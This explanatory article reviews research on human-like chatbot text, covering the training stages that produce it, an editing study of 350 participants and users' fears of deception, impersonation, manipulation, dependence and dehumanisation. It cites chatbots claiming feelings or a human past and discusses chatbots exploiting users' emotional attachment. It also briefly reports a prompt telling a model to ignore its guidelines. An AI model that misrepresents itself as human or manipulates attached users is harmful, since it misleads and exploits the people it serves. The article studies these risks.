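# Risks of human-like chatbot text as users see them: deception, impersonation, emotional manipulation, dependence and dehumanisation

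## What makes chatbot text seem human

A chatbot is a computer program that replies to messages in ordinary language. Most current chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on a language model, which developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next and then usually train further to act as an assistant. Chatbot replies often read as if a person had written them. They contain the word "I", apologies for mistakes and sympathy over bad news, and some describe the chatbot as having a family or eating a meal. Companies often want this effect, but it also worries people, for reasons including fraud, loneliness and the fear that talking machines will degrade human contact.

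Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human qualities to something that is not human. DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues (2025) stress in *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* that it is a perception. Chatbot text contains cues, such as an apology or a first name, but whether a reader gets the impression of somebody behind the words also depends on the reader, and two people can differ over the same sentence. Neither the cues nor the impression shows what the system is or whether it has feelings or thoughts.

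*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) shows that a chatbot's text can be a poor guide to the system that produces it. Šekrst put the same questions, 25 times each, to OLMo 2, a small open model. To "Are you conscious?" the model produced a denial 23 times. When the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it produced an affirmation 19 times. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 cases, with details such as birdsong and a jog through the park. The answers changed with the wording of the request, and Šekrst found no sign that they depended on any inner state. On this argument, a chatbot's denial that it has feelings is no better evidence than its claim to have them. OLMo 2 is far smaller than commercial assistants, and Šekrst leaves open whether those would behave the same way.

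### Five kinds of cue

*Dehumanizing Machines* (Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) had 350 people edit chatbot text to make it less human-like. It also reviewed 20 earlier papers and sorted the cues they mention into five kinds. The sample sentences below are real outputs collected by DeVrio and colleagues.

| Kind of cue | What the text suggests | Sample output |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings or opinions | Emotions, beliefs or values | "I'm excited for you!" (Replika, a companion chatbot) |
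| Social skills | An ability to relate to others | "nice to meet you!" (Pi, an assistant from Inflection) |
| Cognitive abilities | An ability to think or decide | "I am very introspective and often can be found thinking" (Google's LaMDA) |
| Sense of self | Awareness of a personal identity | "I have my own personality" (Microsoft's Bing Chat) |
| Physical actions | A body, or experience of the physical world | "about to make dinner for the fam" (Kindroid, a companion chatbot) |

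The kinds of human-like text overlap. Cheng and colleagues point out that the phrase "I'm sorry" alone suggests an emotion, empathy for the user and a self that feels both.

DeVrio and colleagues used finer categories. They gathered 395 chatbot replies from 50 news articles, social media posts and research papers, most of them from 2022 to 2024, and marked every phrase that a reader might take as human. They added sources in batches of ten until no new type appeared, which gave 19 types. Some of these had received little attention before. Text can suggest vulnerability, as when Bing Chat produced "I felt hurt and angry by your actions and words", or a right to privacy, as when it described a conversation with a journalist as "supposed to be private". "Hmm", a missing capital letter or three dots in mid-sentence can also suggest someone choosing how to talk. Because the collection included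 only replies that someone had publicly described as human-like or harmful, the taxonomy shows the range of cues but not how common each one is.

The cues that make chatbot text seem human are hard to remove. A chatbot that writes "I'm just a language model!" is denying that it is human, yet DeVrio and colleagues note that the sentence can also suggest a speaker who assesses itself. Hedging with "maybe" may warn readers that an answer could be wrong while giving the impression of a mind that knows its own limits. Because people produce and interpret language, no wording is free of human traces, so developers can reduce the cues or change their mix but cannot eliminate them.

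Everyday replies are milder than the famous cases. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (Karami, Lutz and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,000 ChatGPT replies from a public archive, along with replies to 100 prompts designed to draw out human-like text. Half of the 2,000 were picked because they contained words like "I" and "you". The paper's 17 kinds of human-like behaviour cover phrases as ordinary as "Glad you enjoyed it!" and "I apologize for the confusion".

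Products also differ in how human-like their text is. In *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, Ayad and Mitra (2026) gave four models 690 simulated requests to judge who was in the wrong in a family or workplace quarrel. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used first-person pronouns in 84% of its replies and OpenAI's GPT 4.1 Mini in 12%, but GPT 4.1 Mini scored highest on HumT, an automatic measure of human-like style. A chatbot can largely avoid "I" and still sound warm, so counting pronouns is a poor way to judge how human a product seems.

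### Where the cues come from

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they feed the model hundreds of billions or trillions of words and word fragments from books, web pages and other sources, and adjust it to predict the next fragment. People wrote most of this text, and they wrote about their lives. According to *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024), about a fifth of the dialogues in commonly used training sources mention things like crying at a film or laughing at a joke. A model that imitates these ordinary remarks produces text that implies it has lived a human life.

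Pretraining alone does not produce a chatbot. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a large model, Llama 3.1 405B, straight after this stage. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model continued it like a document instead of answering it like a question. It gave George W. Bush's name, then went on to the governor of Florida, John McCain and a dated news item.

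A model learns to say "I" as an assistant in the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, when developers train it further on a small set of example dialogues between a user and a helpful assistant. Šekrst could trace this in OLMo 2 because its developers published the model at each stage, along with much of the training text. The phrase "as an AI language model" appears about 0.28 times per billion word fragments in a close stand-in for the pretraining text, and about 2,660 times per billion in the example dialogues. The share of sampled outputs in which the model spoke as an AI in the first person rose from 1.8% before fine-tuning to 31% afterwards. The pretrained model could already write about chatbots, mostly when a prompt asked it to continue a story about one. Fine-tuning taught it to write as the chatbot, using 0.65 billion fragments compared with four trillion in pretraining.

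Even then, first-person AI talk depends on how the messages are formatted. Chat software wraps each message in hidden markers that show whose turn it is. When Šekrst left the markers out, the share of the finished model's outputs containing such talk fell from 34% to 5%.

In the last stage of training, human raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the chatbot towards answers that score well. Some methods skip the second model and learn from the choices directly. Raters judge only the words, so if they prefer the friendlier of two replies, training makes friendly replies more common, whatever is happening inside the system. Akbulut and colleagues add that human-like cues can also appear as a side effect when developers are pursuing other goals,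 such as helpfulness or harmlessness.

It is hard to tell how much of a commercial chatbot's warmth comes from ratings, because the leading companies do not release versions of their models from each stage of training. In OLMo 2, training on ratings hardly changed how often the model wrote in the first person as an AI, but it cut how often the model's text affirmed inner experience in response to direct questions from 25% to 12%. Ratings can therefore shape what a chatbot's text claims about itself, though in this one model the first-person voice was already present before that training.

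Deliberate product choices add to the effect of training. Companies give a chatbot a name, a voice or a face, and put it in a chat window with an icon that suggests someone is typing. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports a test of such choices on 2,400 people in six countries. The more human-like chatbot was called Alex, had a human emoji for a portrait, wrote informally and varied the speed of its replies. The human-like design increased anthropomorphism even though the researchers had told all participants they were talking to a language model.

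Developers have good reasons to make chatbots seem human. People already know how to talk to one another, so a program that converses needs little instruction, which particularly helps children, older people and some people with disabilities. Karami and colleagues also list engagement, rapport, comfort and motivation as benefits, for instance motivation to keep to a treatment or a course of study. There are commercial motives too, since a customer who trusts the assistant may be more likely to complete a purchase. But as early as 1993, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman advised against having machines call themselves "I". The gains also do not seem to be automatic, because the effects on engagement and trust were mixed in the six-country experiment. Still, a chatbot with no human touches would be less pleasant and harder for many people to use, and anyone arguing against human-like text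 has to take that into account.

### Why people respond to a machine they know is a machine

The tendency is much older than language models. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built ELIZA between 1964 and 1966. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* describes it as the first chatbot. As Weizenbaum explained in *ELIZA* (1966), the program scanned a typed sentence for keywords and rearranged it by rule. If a user typed "It seems that you hate me", the rule for "you" followed later by "me" split the sentence into four parts, dropped the first, swapped the pronouns and put a stock phrase in front, which gave "What makes you think I hate you". The rule worked the same way whatever verb stood in the middle. If a user typed that they were depressed, another rule produced an expression of sorrow that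 Weizenbaum had written beforehand.

Weizenbaum modelled ELIZA's best-known set of rules on a psychotherapist because a therapist can hold a conversation without showing any knowledge of its subject. If a patient mentions a boat trip and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the request has a purpose. ELIZA's users made the same assumption, and credited the program with insight and background knowledge that were, in Weizenbaum's phrase, "the speaker's contribution to the conversation".

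Weizenbaum wrote that some people who tried ELIZA were "very hard to convince" that it was not human, and he saw "a certain danger" in how easily a program could keep up an illusion of understanding. He did not say how many people reacted this way. Because they believed ELIZA was human, their reactions don't show how people behave when they know they are talking to a program.

Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford, described experiments in *Computers Are Social Actors* (Nass, 1992) in which even people who knew computers well applied social rules to them, such as the rule that praise from others counts for more than self-praise. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Are people polite to computers?*, 30 people did a task with a text-based computer and then rated its performance. Some gave their ratings on the same computer, some on an identical computer beside it, and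 some on paper. People rated the computer more favourably when they answered on that same computer, much as they might spare the feelings of a person who asked to their face. The comparison with the identical computer rules out the possibility that people are simply more generous on a screen. A second study, also with 30 people, found the same with computers that spoke. Both studies were small, with roughly ten people in each condition.

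Participants in this research typically denied having been polite. The magazine BYTE reported that Nass and his colleague Byron Reeves also found that users showed a measurable bodily response to random praise from a computer while insisting that such praise meant nothing to them. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, concluded that people apply social rules to computers "mindlessly", out of habit and without thinking about what they are dealing with. Someone can be polite to a machine without believing that it has feelings, so social behaviour alone does not show that a user has been fooled.

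Reeves and Nass went further in *The Media Equation*, a book whose publisher describes dealings with computers as identical to real social relationships. Later research, reviewed by Akbulut and colleagues, suggests that people adjust how socially they behave to the human-like cues a particular technology offers, rather than treating every machine as a person. If so, what a chatbot writes affects how socially people behave towards it.

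The psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed in 2007, in Akbulut and colleagues' summary, that people reason about unfamiliar things from what they know best, which is other people. A cue that resembles human behaviour brings that knowledge to mind, mostly without any conscious decision, so a sympathetic sentence makes the reader imagine someone who feels sympathy. Two motives strengthen the tendency. People want to explain and predict whatever they are dealing with, and a familiar human pattern makes an opaque system feel less unpredictable. They also want company. In a 2013 experiment by Friederike Eyssel and Natalia Reich, people who had been made more aware of their own loneliness saw a vaguely humanoid robot as markedly more human. The experiment used a robot rather than text, but if the result carries over, the same chatbot reply will seem more human to lonelier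 readers.

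## What users said they feared, and how they were asked

Cheng and colleagues set out to collect ways of making chatbot text less human-like, not to study people's fears. Earlier researchers had suggested few ways of doing this, and of 11 earlier papers that proposed changes to a system's text, only five tested whether the changes made it seem less human. The word "dehumanizing" in the title of their paper refers to this editing of machines' text, not to the dehumanisation of people that some participants feared. Participants described their worries in response to a single question at the end of the editing task, so the value of their answers as evidence depends partly on what they had read and done by then.

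### The editing task

In July 2024, after three pilot rounds, the researchers recruited 350 English speakers in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The task took 16 minutes on average and paid $15 an hour. Each participant worked through four exchanges, each with one message from a user and one reply from a language model. Two people read each of the 700 exchanges.

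The exchanges came from existing collections, in seven samples of 100. Two samples came from PRISM, a project in which people talked to a range of models and rated the replies; one covered any topic and the other covered values and controversial subjects. A third came from a collection of a million real conversations with 25 models, and a fourth from DICES, in which people tried to provoke Google's LaMDA into unsafe replies. The other three came from UltraFeedback, a set of model replies to instructions, to questions with a common but misleading answer, and to prompts taken from real use. Each exchange was 50 to 500 characters long. The models included GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, which are now several generations old.

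The researchers chose this mixture to include both blatant cases, such as a model claiming to be a person, and mild ones, such as ordinary politeness. It is not a representative sample of what chatbots write, so any percentage from the study describes only these exchanges.

For each exchange, participants highlighted the words that seemed human-like and rated the whole reply on a five-point scale. They then ticked which of the five kinds of cue it contained, with further boxes for "other" and "none", and described any other human-like qualities in their own words. Finally, they rewrote the reply to make it less human-like, or wrote "No change". They had to spend at least a minute on each exchange. The researchers asked how the text seemed "to you" because they wanted a range of views and did not assume there was a correct answer.

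Participants could also consult three worked examples. In one, the reply "I'm just an AI, I don't have personal opinions or beliefs" became "AI systems do not have personal opinions or beliefs", with the explanation that "I" might suggest a sense of self. In another, a user wrote about having a breakdown, and the sample rewrite removed the chatbot's expression of sympathy and added a reminder that the user was dealing with an AI-based chat system.

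### What participants marked and changed

At least one participant found something human-like in about 80% of the exchanges. The most common cues were feelings or opinions, at 46% of exchanges, followed by social skills (42%), cognitive abilities (40%), a sense of self (38%) and physical actions (18%). Participants almost always marked the word "I". Many also marked features that a designer might think neutral. Long answers gave an impression of reasoning, "Confidence: 100%" suggested an ability to feel doubt, and "we" suggested that the system was "categorizing itself with humans".

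Participants ticked "other human-like qualities" in about 17% of exchanges. Most of their explanations described the same five kinds in more detail, but they also named one new kind, mistakes. Some readers saw grammatical slips and factual errors as "similar to human error". These readers apparently expected a machine to be correct, although language models often make factual errors.

The percentages would be much lower if two readers had to agree on each cue. Cheng and colleagues found agreement on feelings or opinions in 36% of the exchanges where anyone had marked that cue. The figure was 30% for social skills, 24% for a sense of self, 20% for cognitive abilities and 9% for physical actions. These numbers need caution because the paper defines agreement as two readers out of three but elsewhere gives two readers per exchange. The researchers also warn that the levels probably depend on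 the particular examples. The low agreement is consistent with human-likeness depending on the reader as well as the text, although some participants may have forgotten to tick a box.

The researchers identified 28 kinds of edit in the rewrites, 13 already in the literature and 15 new. Most remove something, such as "I", apologies, advice, sympathy or questions about the user's views. Others add sources, an admission of limits or a statement that the text comes from an AI. Participants added "maybe" to opinions and deleted it from facts, in both cases to make the text sound more objective. Some edits probably failed, such as when a participant changed a chatbot's claim that it had been a teenager to say it had been a "young AI".

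### The closing question

After the four rewrites, participants read a statement expressing a preference for AI text that seems more human-like. They chose one of five answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and explained their reasoning in a text box. The question did not mention risk, so participants who wrote about dangers did so unprompted.

Participants' answers were spread across all five options. Many said human-like text was easier to deal with and more natural, intuitive or entertaining, and many were worried. Cheng and colleagues quote the worries in short phrases, which fall into five groups.

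| Worry | Participants' words | What would have to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred reality and deception | "blur the lines of reality"; "misleading or even deceptive" | Readers lose track of what is human and what is machine, or form other false beliefs |
| Impersonation and fraud | "impersonate an actual human"; "fraud or exploitation" | Readers take the text for a person's, and somebody exploits the mistake |
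| Emotional manipulation | "emotional manipulation" | Text steers people's choices by exploiting their feelings |
| Dependence | "too dependent on AI" | Users accept wrong answers, or come to need the chatbot for comfort |
| Dehumanisation | undermining "the role of a human being" | People come to regard or treat other people as less than fully human |

Some of these phrases are ambiguous. "Too dependent on AI" could describe a student who no longer checks a chatbot's answers or a lonely person who talks to nobody else. These are different problems with different evidence, and it is unclear which one the participant meant. The remark about the role of a human being could be about respect for people or about jobs, and the researchers filed it under dehumanisation. Another participant wrote that "ai can never replace a human with a heart", which could express a fear of replacement or confidence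 that it will not happen.

Participants expressed a few even vaguer worries without saying what would go wrong. They called some replies "creepy" and "dystopian", and one wrote of a "possibly dangerous future".

Other objections had little to do with harm. One participant wanted AI to remain "a tool not an emotional intelligence", and another did not need it "to try and be my friend". Some thought human-like text "forced and fake" or "less helpful", or wanted AI systems to be objective first. One called it "uncanny, even infantilizing", which is closer to a complaint about being patronised than to any of the five worries. Counting everyone who disagreed with the statement would therefore overstate how many saw a danger.

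Some participants liked human-like text for the same effects that others feared. One strongly preferred it because it "makes me feel very confident about the response generated", and another found it "more compelling" because it resembled an educated point of view. Both described trust that came from an answer's style, which could plausibly lead to over-reliance. A third thought human-like text was "better suited for loneliness", a use that a more anxious participant might have seen as the beginning of dependence. If these answers are typical, asking people whether they like human-like text is a poor way to find out whether it is good for them.

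Among participants who chose the neutral option, one said it "depends on the context", another did not care "as long as I get an answer", and a third wrote that the matter was unimportant because "generally I know if I'm talking to a machine". The third answer is a reasonable reply to the fear of impersonation but a weaker one to the other worries, since people in the experiments by Nass and colleagues behaved politely towards computers they knew were computers.

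### How far the task shaped the answers

The welcome page began by stating that AI-generated texts "that seem too humanlike can be problematic", and the same sentence headed the instructions and worked examples. Participants then spent about a quarter of an hour finding and removing human-like features. They gave their opinions of such features only after this warning and practice.

One possible result is a demand effect, in which participants guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Online surveys seem fairly resistant to this. Mummolo and Peterson (2019), in *Demand effects in survey experiments*, tested for it by giving some of more than 12,000 participants information about the purpose of the research. Gaurav Sood, in *Hey! Participants in survey experiments aren’t paying attention* (2019), summed up the effect on people's answers as "not much". Sood's explanation,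 that many participants had hardly noticed the information, is less reassuring. The information raised the share who could identify the hypothesis by at most 25 percentage points, and often by ten or fewer.

Inattention is probably not the whole explanation. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* covers 2,254 participants, also recruited on Prolific, who played a money-sharing game, judged a moral dilemma or took part in an exercise on attitudes towards a group. Those given information about the hypothesis changed their beliefs about what the researchers expected, but there was no sign that they changed their behaviour to match. So it seems unlikely that many of the 350 participants invented worries to please the researchers.

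A warning can also influence people who have no wish to please, by changing what they notice and which reasons occur to them. The evidence on this effect gives more cause for concern. MIT News reported in 2023 on an experiment in which researchers introduced the same mental health chatbot to different users as caring, neutral or manipulative. The description influenced how people saw the chatbot and how they wrote to it. Most people told it was caring believed this, and they rated its performance higher than people who believed it was manipulative.

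Opinions about AI in general can change just as quickly. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, surveyed 815 people before and after they read a set of articles. The 97 who read about severe dangers from AI changed their views substantially within the session. The others read neutral explanatory articles, and whether these described AI in human terms made no substantial difference to their views. The editing study's warning was much milder, one sentence rather than three articles about catastrophe, but participants had to act on it four times.

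Question order is a common problem in this kind of research. In *From tools to thieves* (2025), a survey of the metaphors people use for AI, Cheng, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an open question at the start may have influenced later answers about trust. For the editing study, Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the exchanges a person edited might have affected their closing answers. Someone who had just read a chatbot reminisce about being a teenager had more reason to think of deception than someone who had read a list of sorted numbers.

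The study has no comparison that would show the size of these effects. Before the task, the researchers asked participants about their general view of AI and how they used it, but they asked about human-like text only at the end. If they had asked half the participants that question at the start, or asked a separate group who did no editing, they could have estimated how much the task changed people's answers.

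There are still two reasons to think the worries were partly the participants' own. First, the welcome page described human-like text as problematic without saying why, and the worked examples explained cues, not harms. Neither mentioned fraud, impersonation or manipulation, so participants must have got those ideas from somewhere else. Second, the researchers had a somewhat different list of concerns. Cheng's lecture slides, *Measuring and controlling anthropomorphism*, list nine possible harms, including a diminished sense of agency, the disclosure of private information and a tendency to hold the AI morally responsible. None of these three appears in the published answers, while fraud appears in the answers but not on the slides. This comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers chose which answers to quote and the two lists overlap on deception, dependence and dehumanisation.

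The spread of preferences also suggests that the framing did not overwhelm people's own opinions. If it had, most of them should have rejected human-like text by the end, but many did not, even after being paid to remove it.

The choice of participants may have pushed the results the other way. The advertisement on Prolific mentioned "human-like AI", and Cheng and colleagues suspect that it attracted people keener on the subject than the public at large. Participants' general attitudes to AI were mostly neutral or somewhat positive, and most used it several times a month. Enthusiasts might worry less than average, while the framing encouraged people to worry more, and these data don't show which influence was larger. The sample also leaves out people in other countries, whose attitudes to human-like machines may differ considerably.

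Even without these problems, the study could not show how common each worry is. Two of the researchers independently coded the rewrites in batches until no new kinds of edit appeared. The researchers report no similar analysis of the closing answers, which they say only came from "many" participants. "Emotional manipulation" might have been on the minds of a hundred people or of one. The quotations suggest what drawbacks come to mind for people who have just edited chatbot text, but how often the paper mentions a fear does not indicate how many participants shared it.

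The researchers also did not ask participants whether any of these things had happened to them. Apart from the unease, the published worries are predictions, often about other people. For example, one participant found human-like AI scary because "it could have the ability to impersonate an actual human". Short exchanges with strangers' chatbots could hardly have given anyone direct experience of dependence on one. People might also not notice some of the harms that affect them. The researchers point out that language can influence readers without their awareness. Someone manipulated by a chatbot might well report that it was friendly and easy to talk to.

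## Earlier warnings about human-like machines

Researchers had already raised most of these worries, some of them decades before language models existed. A few ran experiments, some argued from principle, and many, in recent papers, inferred what chatbots might do from research on robots and voice assistants.

### Before language models

Quintanar, Crowell and colleagues (1982), in *Human-computer interaction*, tested two styles of computer text on 26 undergraduates preparing for a psychology quiz. In one, the computer was called Carl, used "I", greeted students by first name and asked them to "ring my doorbell" by pressing Enter. The other was titled "Mechanical Teaching-Aid", gave each student a number and acknowledged answers with "affirmation registered". Students had 17 minutes to study a textbook chapter, deliberately too little time to do well. After the first quiz, they could study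 for up to another hour before a second.

Students judged the human-like computer less honest than the mechanical one. The researchers suggest that people associate machines with objectivity, so a human manner makes a computer seem more biased. The wording may also have contributed, because a student could reasonably have found it a little dishonest. Carl's text described the computer as "busy with other things right now" and contrasted the terminal, "just a dumb machine", with "you and me".

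The evidence that students held the human-like computer more responsible for their results was weaker. They mostly blamed their poor first score on the short study time, and they rated their own influence on both results above the computer's. Quintanar and colleagues had worried that students who shifted responsibility to a computer might lose motivation. They found no sign of this, though they note that blaming the time limit may have prevented it. Both groups studied for about the same length of time before the second quiz, and students with the human-like version scored higher on both quizzes. The experiment cannot show which cues mattered, because it had so few students and the two versions differed in everything from pronouns to layout. Crowell later wrote in *Human-Computer Interaction* that this line of work reportedly helped inspire Microsoft Bob, a software agent, so some engineers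 apparently took it as encouragement.

Ben Shneiderman, who headed the Human-Computer Interaction Laboratory at the University of Maryland, opposed human-like machines on principle. In *Beyond Intelligent Machines*, a magazine column from January 1993, he objected to calling computers "intelligent". He argued that the label limits designers' ambitions to imitating a butler, and that people want tools they can predict and control. His other two objections are closer to what the participants feared. He argued that people who believe a computer is intelligent will feel less responsible when something goes wrong, and he had collected newspaper headlines that already blamed the machine, such as "Victims of Computer Error Go Hungry". He also warned of dehumanisation, three decades before the editing study, writing that anyone who confuses the treatment of machines with the treatment of people "may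 end up treating people like machines".

The column gives no evidence for that last claim. Its one user study, with 18 people, found on-screen sliders more effective than typed questions for searching homes for sale, which is a matter of convenience. Parts of the column are also out of date, such as the verdict that conversing with a computer is "clumsy and slow". Shneiderman (1993), in *A nonanthropomorphic style guide*, dealt more directly with wording. According to the literature review by Cheng and colleagues, he told designers to drop "I" and to replace verbs such as "think" and "understand" with "process" or "compute". He warned that human-like wording can cause "deception, anxiety, confusion". Participants in 2024 made many of the same edits and expressed the same concern about deception.

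Not all designers agreed. *In Defense of Anthropomorphism* holds that characters work because people recognise human traits in them, even in distorted form, and empathise with them. Critics of human-like text could accept this explanation, but they dispute whether the empathy is good for the user.

Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn wrote about responsibility in *Human agency and responsible computing* (1992). Cheng, DeVrio and colleagues apply their concern to current systems in *I Am the One and Only, Your Cyber BFF* (2024). Text that claims feelings, understanding or free will may weaken people's sense of agency, the sense that they are the ones who decide and act. People might then hold the system morally responsible for what happens. A program cannot answer for a mistake, so blaming it excuses whoever built it, sold it or followed its advice. The 1982 experiment is consistent with only a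 small shift of this kind.

*Cyber BFF* is a call for research and reports no experiment. It argues that researchers who focus on better-known problems, such as unfair treatment of particular groups, can overlook emotional dependence or the imitation of real people without their consent. It also criticises training on human ratings, because raters do not consider whether a sentence that is friendly from a person is appropriate from a machine. The same sentence may be hollow and deceptive when there is no commitment behind it. The five people who wrote *Cyber BFF* also ran the editing study, and the paper appeared in October 2024, after their participants had answered. Its overlap with the participants' worries therefore does not independently confirm those worries.

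### How human-like text might lead to harm

In the passages that Cheng and colleagues quote, *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Laura Weidinger and colleagues, 2022) warns that human-like text may lead people to overestimate what a system can do. The result could be "undue confidence, trust, or expectations", followed by disappointment when someone uses the system for something it does badly. This matches the participants' worry about dependence, in the sense of relying on wrong answers.

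Akbulut and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that includes Weidinger, explain in more detail how harm could arise. They think that seeing a chatbot as human-like is unlikely to do harm by itself, but becomes risky when it leads to trust or emotional attachment.

Trust is desirable when it matches what a system can do. Akbulut and colleagues object to trust based on a feeling of closeness, which can grow over repeated conversations but doesn't show that the system is accurate. People who feel close to a chatbot may tell it things they would normally tell only a close friend, partner or relative, and a sympathetic reply can lead them to reveal more. Users can become attached when they start to treat the chatbot as a companion instead of a tool. This attachment gives the chatbot, and the company behind it, considerable influence over what they think and feel.

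Akbulut and colleagues expect five kinds of harm to follow. Users may lose their privacy by giving personal information to a company or an unknown party, often with no way of taking it back. They may also become open to manipulation, for instance by adopting the opinions of a chatbot they love or leaving decisions to it. Akbulut and colleagues regard this as a loss of autonomy even if nobody intended it, and add that someone could deliberately exploit the attachment for gain. Users who rely too much on a chatbot may get wrong medical, legal or financial advice, or unsuitable replies during a mental health crisis when they have no other help.

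The remaining two harms are mostly emotional. A chatbot that has seemed like a friend or partner may suddenly produce nonsense, which can leave the user feeling betrayed. Users may also feel responsible for the chatbot's supposed well-being, check on it compulsively and feel guilty when they fail to meet its needs. Friedman and Kahn raised nearly the opposite problem, in which users pass responsibility to the machine.

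The privacy route has some experimental support. In *Privacy Concerns in Chatbot Interactions* (2020), Carolin Ischen and colleagues compared two chatbots. One was named Sam, had a cartoon of a customer service agent and gave replies such as "gotcha". The other asked its questions without acknowledging the answers. Cheng and colleagues report that people disclosed more to the human-like version and were more willing to follow its recommendations. The effect ran through two intermediate steps: the chatbot seemed more human, and people were then less concerned about privacy. Experimenters can assign people to a chatbot but not to a level of concern, so the evidence for these steps is weaker than if each had been varied separately. Giving details to a customer service chatbot is also very different from confiding in a companion.

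Human-like cues increase trust less reliably than the scheme suggests. Quintanar's students thought the human-like computer was less honest, and the six-country experiment found mixed effects on trust. Akbulut and colleagues cite research suggesting that human-like robots in healthcare can make patients ashamed and reluctant to share important information, which is the opposite of the privacy route. Their evidence on attachment comes largely from voice assistants and companion chatbots. For example, people who felt close to their voice assistant were reluctant to exchange it for an equally capable one. The scheme is probably best read as a list of ways some users could come to harm, not as a forecast for the typical user of an office chatbot.

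Akbulut and colleagues also describe three harms to society that might follow if human-like design became universal:

- Degradation would occur if people came to prefer undemanding conversations with AI to the effort of dealing with one another. They might also carry habits from one to the other. A voice assistant that is female by default and meek when insulted could strengthen stereotypes about women.
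- Disorientation would come from assistants that tell users only what pleases them, until people no longer try to understand anyone else's beliefs.
- Dissatisfaction would spread if AI replaced human contact but could not return affection, leaving large numbers of people lonely.

The paper calls these risks hypothetical and says they cannot guide AI development on their own. Dissatisfaction would also tend to limit degradation, because people who found AI company unsatisfying would have a reason to return to human company. Both could still happen, but only if people kept choosing AI company that left them unhappy or no longer had human alternatives.

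### The works cited for the users' worries

Cheng and colleagues cite four works as examples of earlier research that raised their participants' concerns. Linnea Laestadius and colleagues' study of emotional dependence on Replika fits well, as does Akbulut and colleagues' work on dependence and manipulation. A third work, Emily Bender's *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (2024), also concerns dehumanisation, but it is mainly about how companies build and sell AI and less about whether a chatbot says "I".

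The fourth paper, *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024), is a looser match. In it, Binns and Edwards ask what the law can do for people about whom language models produce falsehoods. Their main example is Binns, whom a website quoted, as a Cambridge professor, on whether robots can feel emotions. He teaches at Oxford and could not remember speaking to the site. Binns and Edwards assume, without proof, that a language model invented the quotation. They also discuss Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT's output named as a guilty party in a bribery scandal he had helped to expose.

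In cases like Hood's, the damage comes almost entirely from what the text says, not how it says it. Removing the "I"s and apologies from a false accusation would leave it just as false and might make it more believable, since some participants in the editing study associated a neutral style with objectivity. Most of the paper concerns remedies, such as suing for libel or using data protection law to have personal information corrected or erased. These would apply equally to a chatbot that wrote in an impersonal style.

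The paper touches on human-like text in two places. The first is its discussion of an invented quotation, which attributes to a real person words they never said. This is a kind of impersonation, although the participant who feared that AI could "impersonate an actual human" may have meant something else. The second is its response to the argument that chatbots cannot damage a reputation because nobody believes them. Binns and Edwards reply that people pay to use these systems, that reputable services build them into their products, and that readers often do not know a language model was involved, as with the Binns quotation. That last point depends on text that can pass for a person's. But they found no conclusive evidence on how far people believe chatbots, and their paper dates from December 2024, five months after the participants wrote their answers.

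### What the users did not mention

The table compares the participants' worries, as far as the researchers quoted them, with those in the scholarly work.

| Possible harm | In the users' quoted replies | Scholars who raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred reality and deception | Yes | Shneiderman |
| Impersonation and fraud | Yes | Binns and Edwards, in part |
| Emotional manipulation | Yes | Akbulut and colleagues |
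| Dependence | Yes | Weidinger and colleagues; Laestadius and colleagues; Akbulut and colleagues |
| Dehumanisation | Yes | Shneiderman; Bender |
| Loss of privacy | No | Ischen and colleagues; Akbulut and colleagues |
| Stereotypes | No | Akbulut and colleagues |
| Guilt towards the machine | No | Akbulut and colleagues |
| Blaming the machine | No | Friedman and Kahn; Shneiderman |
| Disappointed expectations | No | Weidinger and colleagues; Akbulut and colleagues |

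The scholars' agreement is limited evidence for these harms because their papers are not fully independent. Weidinger worked on two of the papers in the table, and Myra Cheng, who led the editing study, co-authored the 2022 taxonomy. Later papers also cite earlier ones, so a harm can appear in many lists without anyone having gathered new evidence for it.

Fraud is the clearest case of a worry that users expressed more directly than scholars. This may be because Akbulut and colleagues examine how a relationship with an assistant could affect someone who has chosen to use it, while a fraud victim may never have chosen to talk to a chatbot.

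The absence of a harm from the users' column is harder to interpret, because the unquoted answers may well have mentioned privacy. Some of the missing harms are also hard to notice. Confiding in a sympathetic chatbot can feel like a good conversation, while any misuse of the information happens later, where the user doesn't see it. Readers are unlikely to see a stereotype as a problem if it matches what they already expect. Akbulut and colleagues say questionnaires can likewise miss over-reliance that users are unaware of, so they recommend also observing how people make decisions.

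This explanation is incomplete. Manipulation and over-reliance are also hard to detect in oneself, yet participants named both, perhaps because it is easy to imagine them happening to someone else. People would almost certainly notice their own guilt or disappointment. It seems more likely that participants didn't mention these feelings because the editing task only had them read strangers' exchanges, which gave them no chance to grow attached to a chatbot or regret confiding in it. Long-term users of companion chatbots would be better placed to report guilt. To study privacy, researchers would need to record what people disclose, as Ischen and colleagues did.

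## How widely these worries are shared

The editing study could not show how many people share its participants' worries, but large opinion surveys can. These surveys mostly measure whether people fear the effects of chatbot replies, rather than whether they like the replies or are affected by them. Someone may enjoy a chatbot's sympathy and still think it bad for people, or dislike it and never come to any harm. Researchers can measure liking by asking people to choose between two replies. To learn about effects, they need experiments or, failing those, reports from people who have used chatbots.

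### What the public fears

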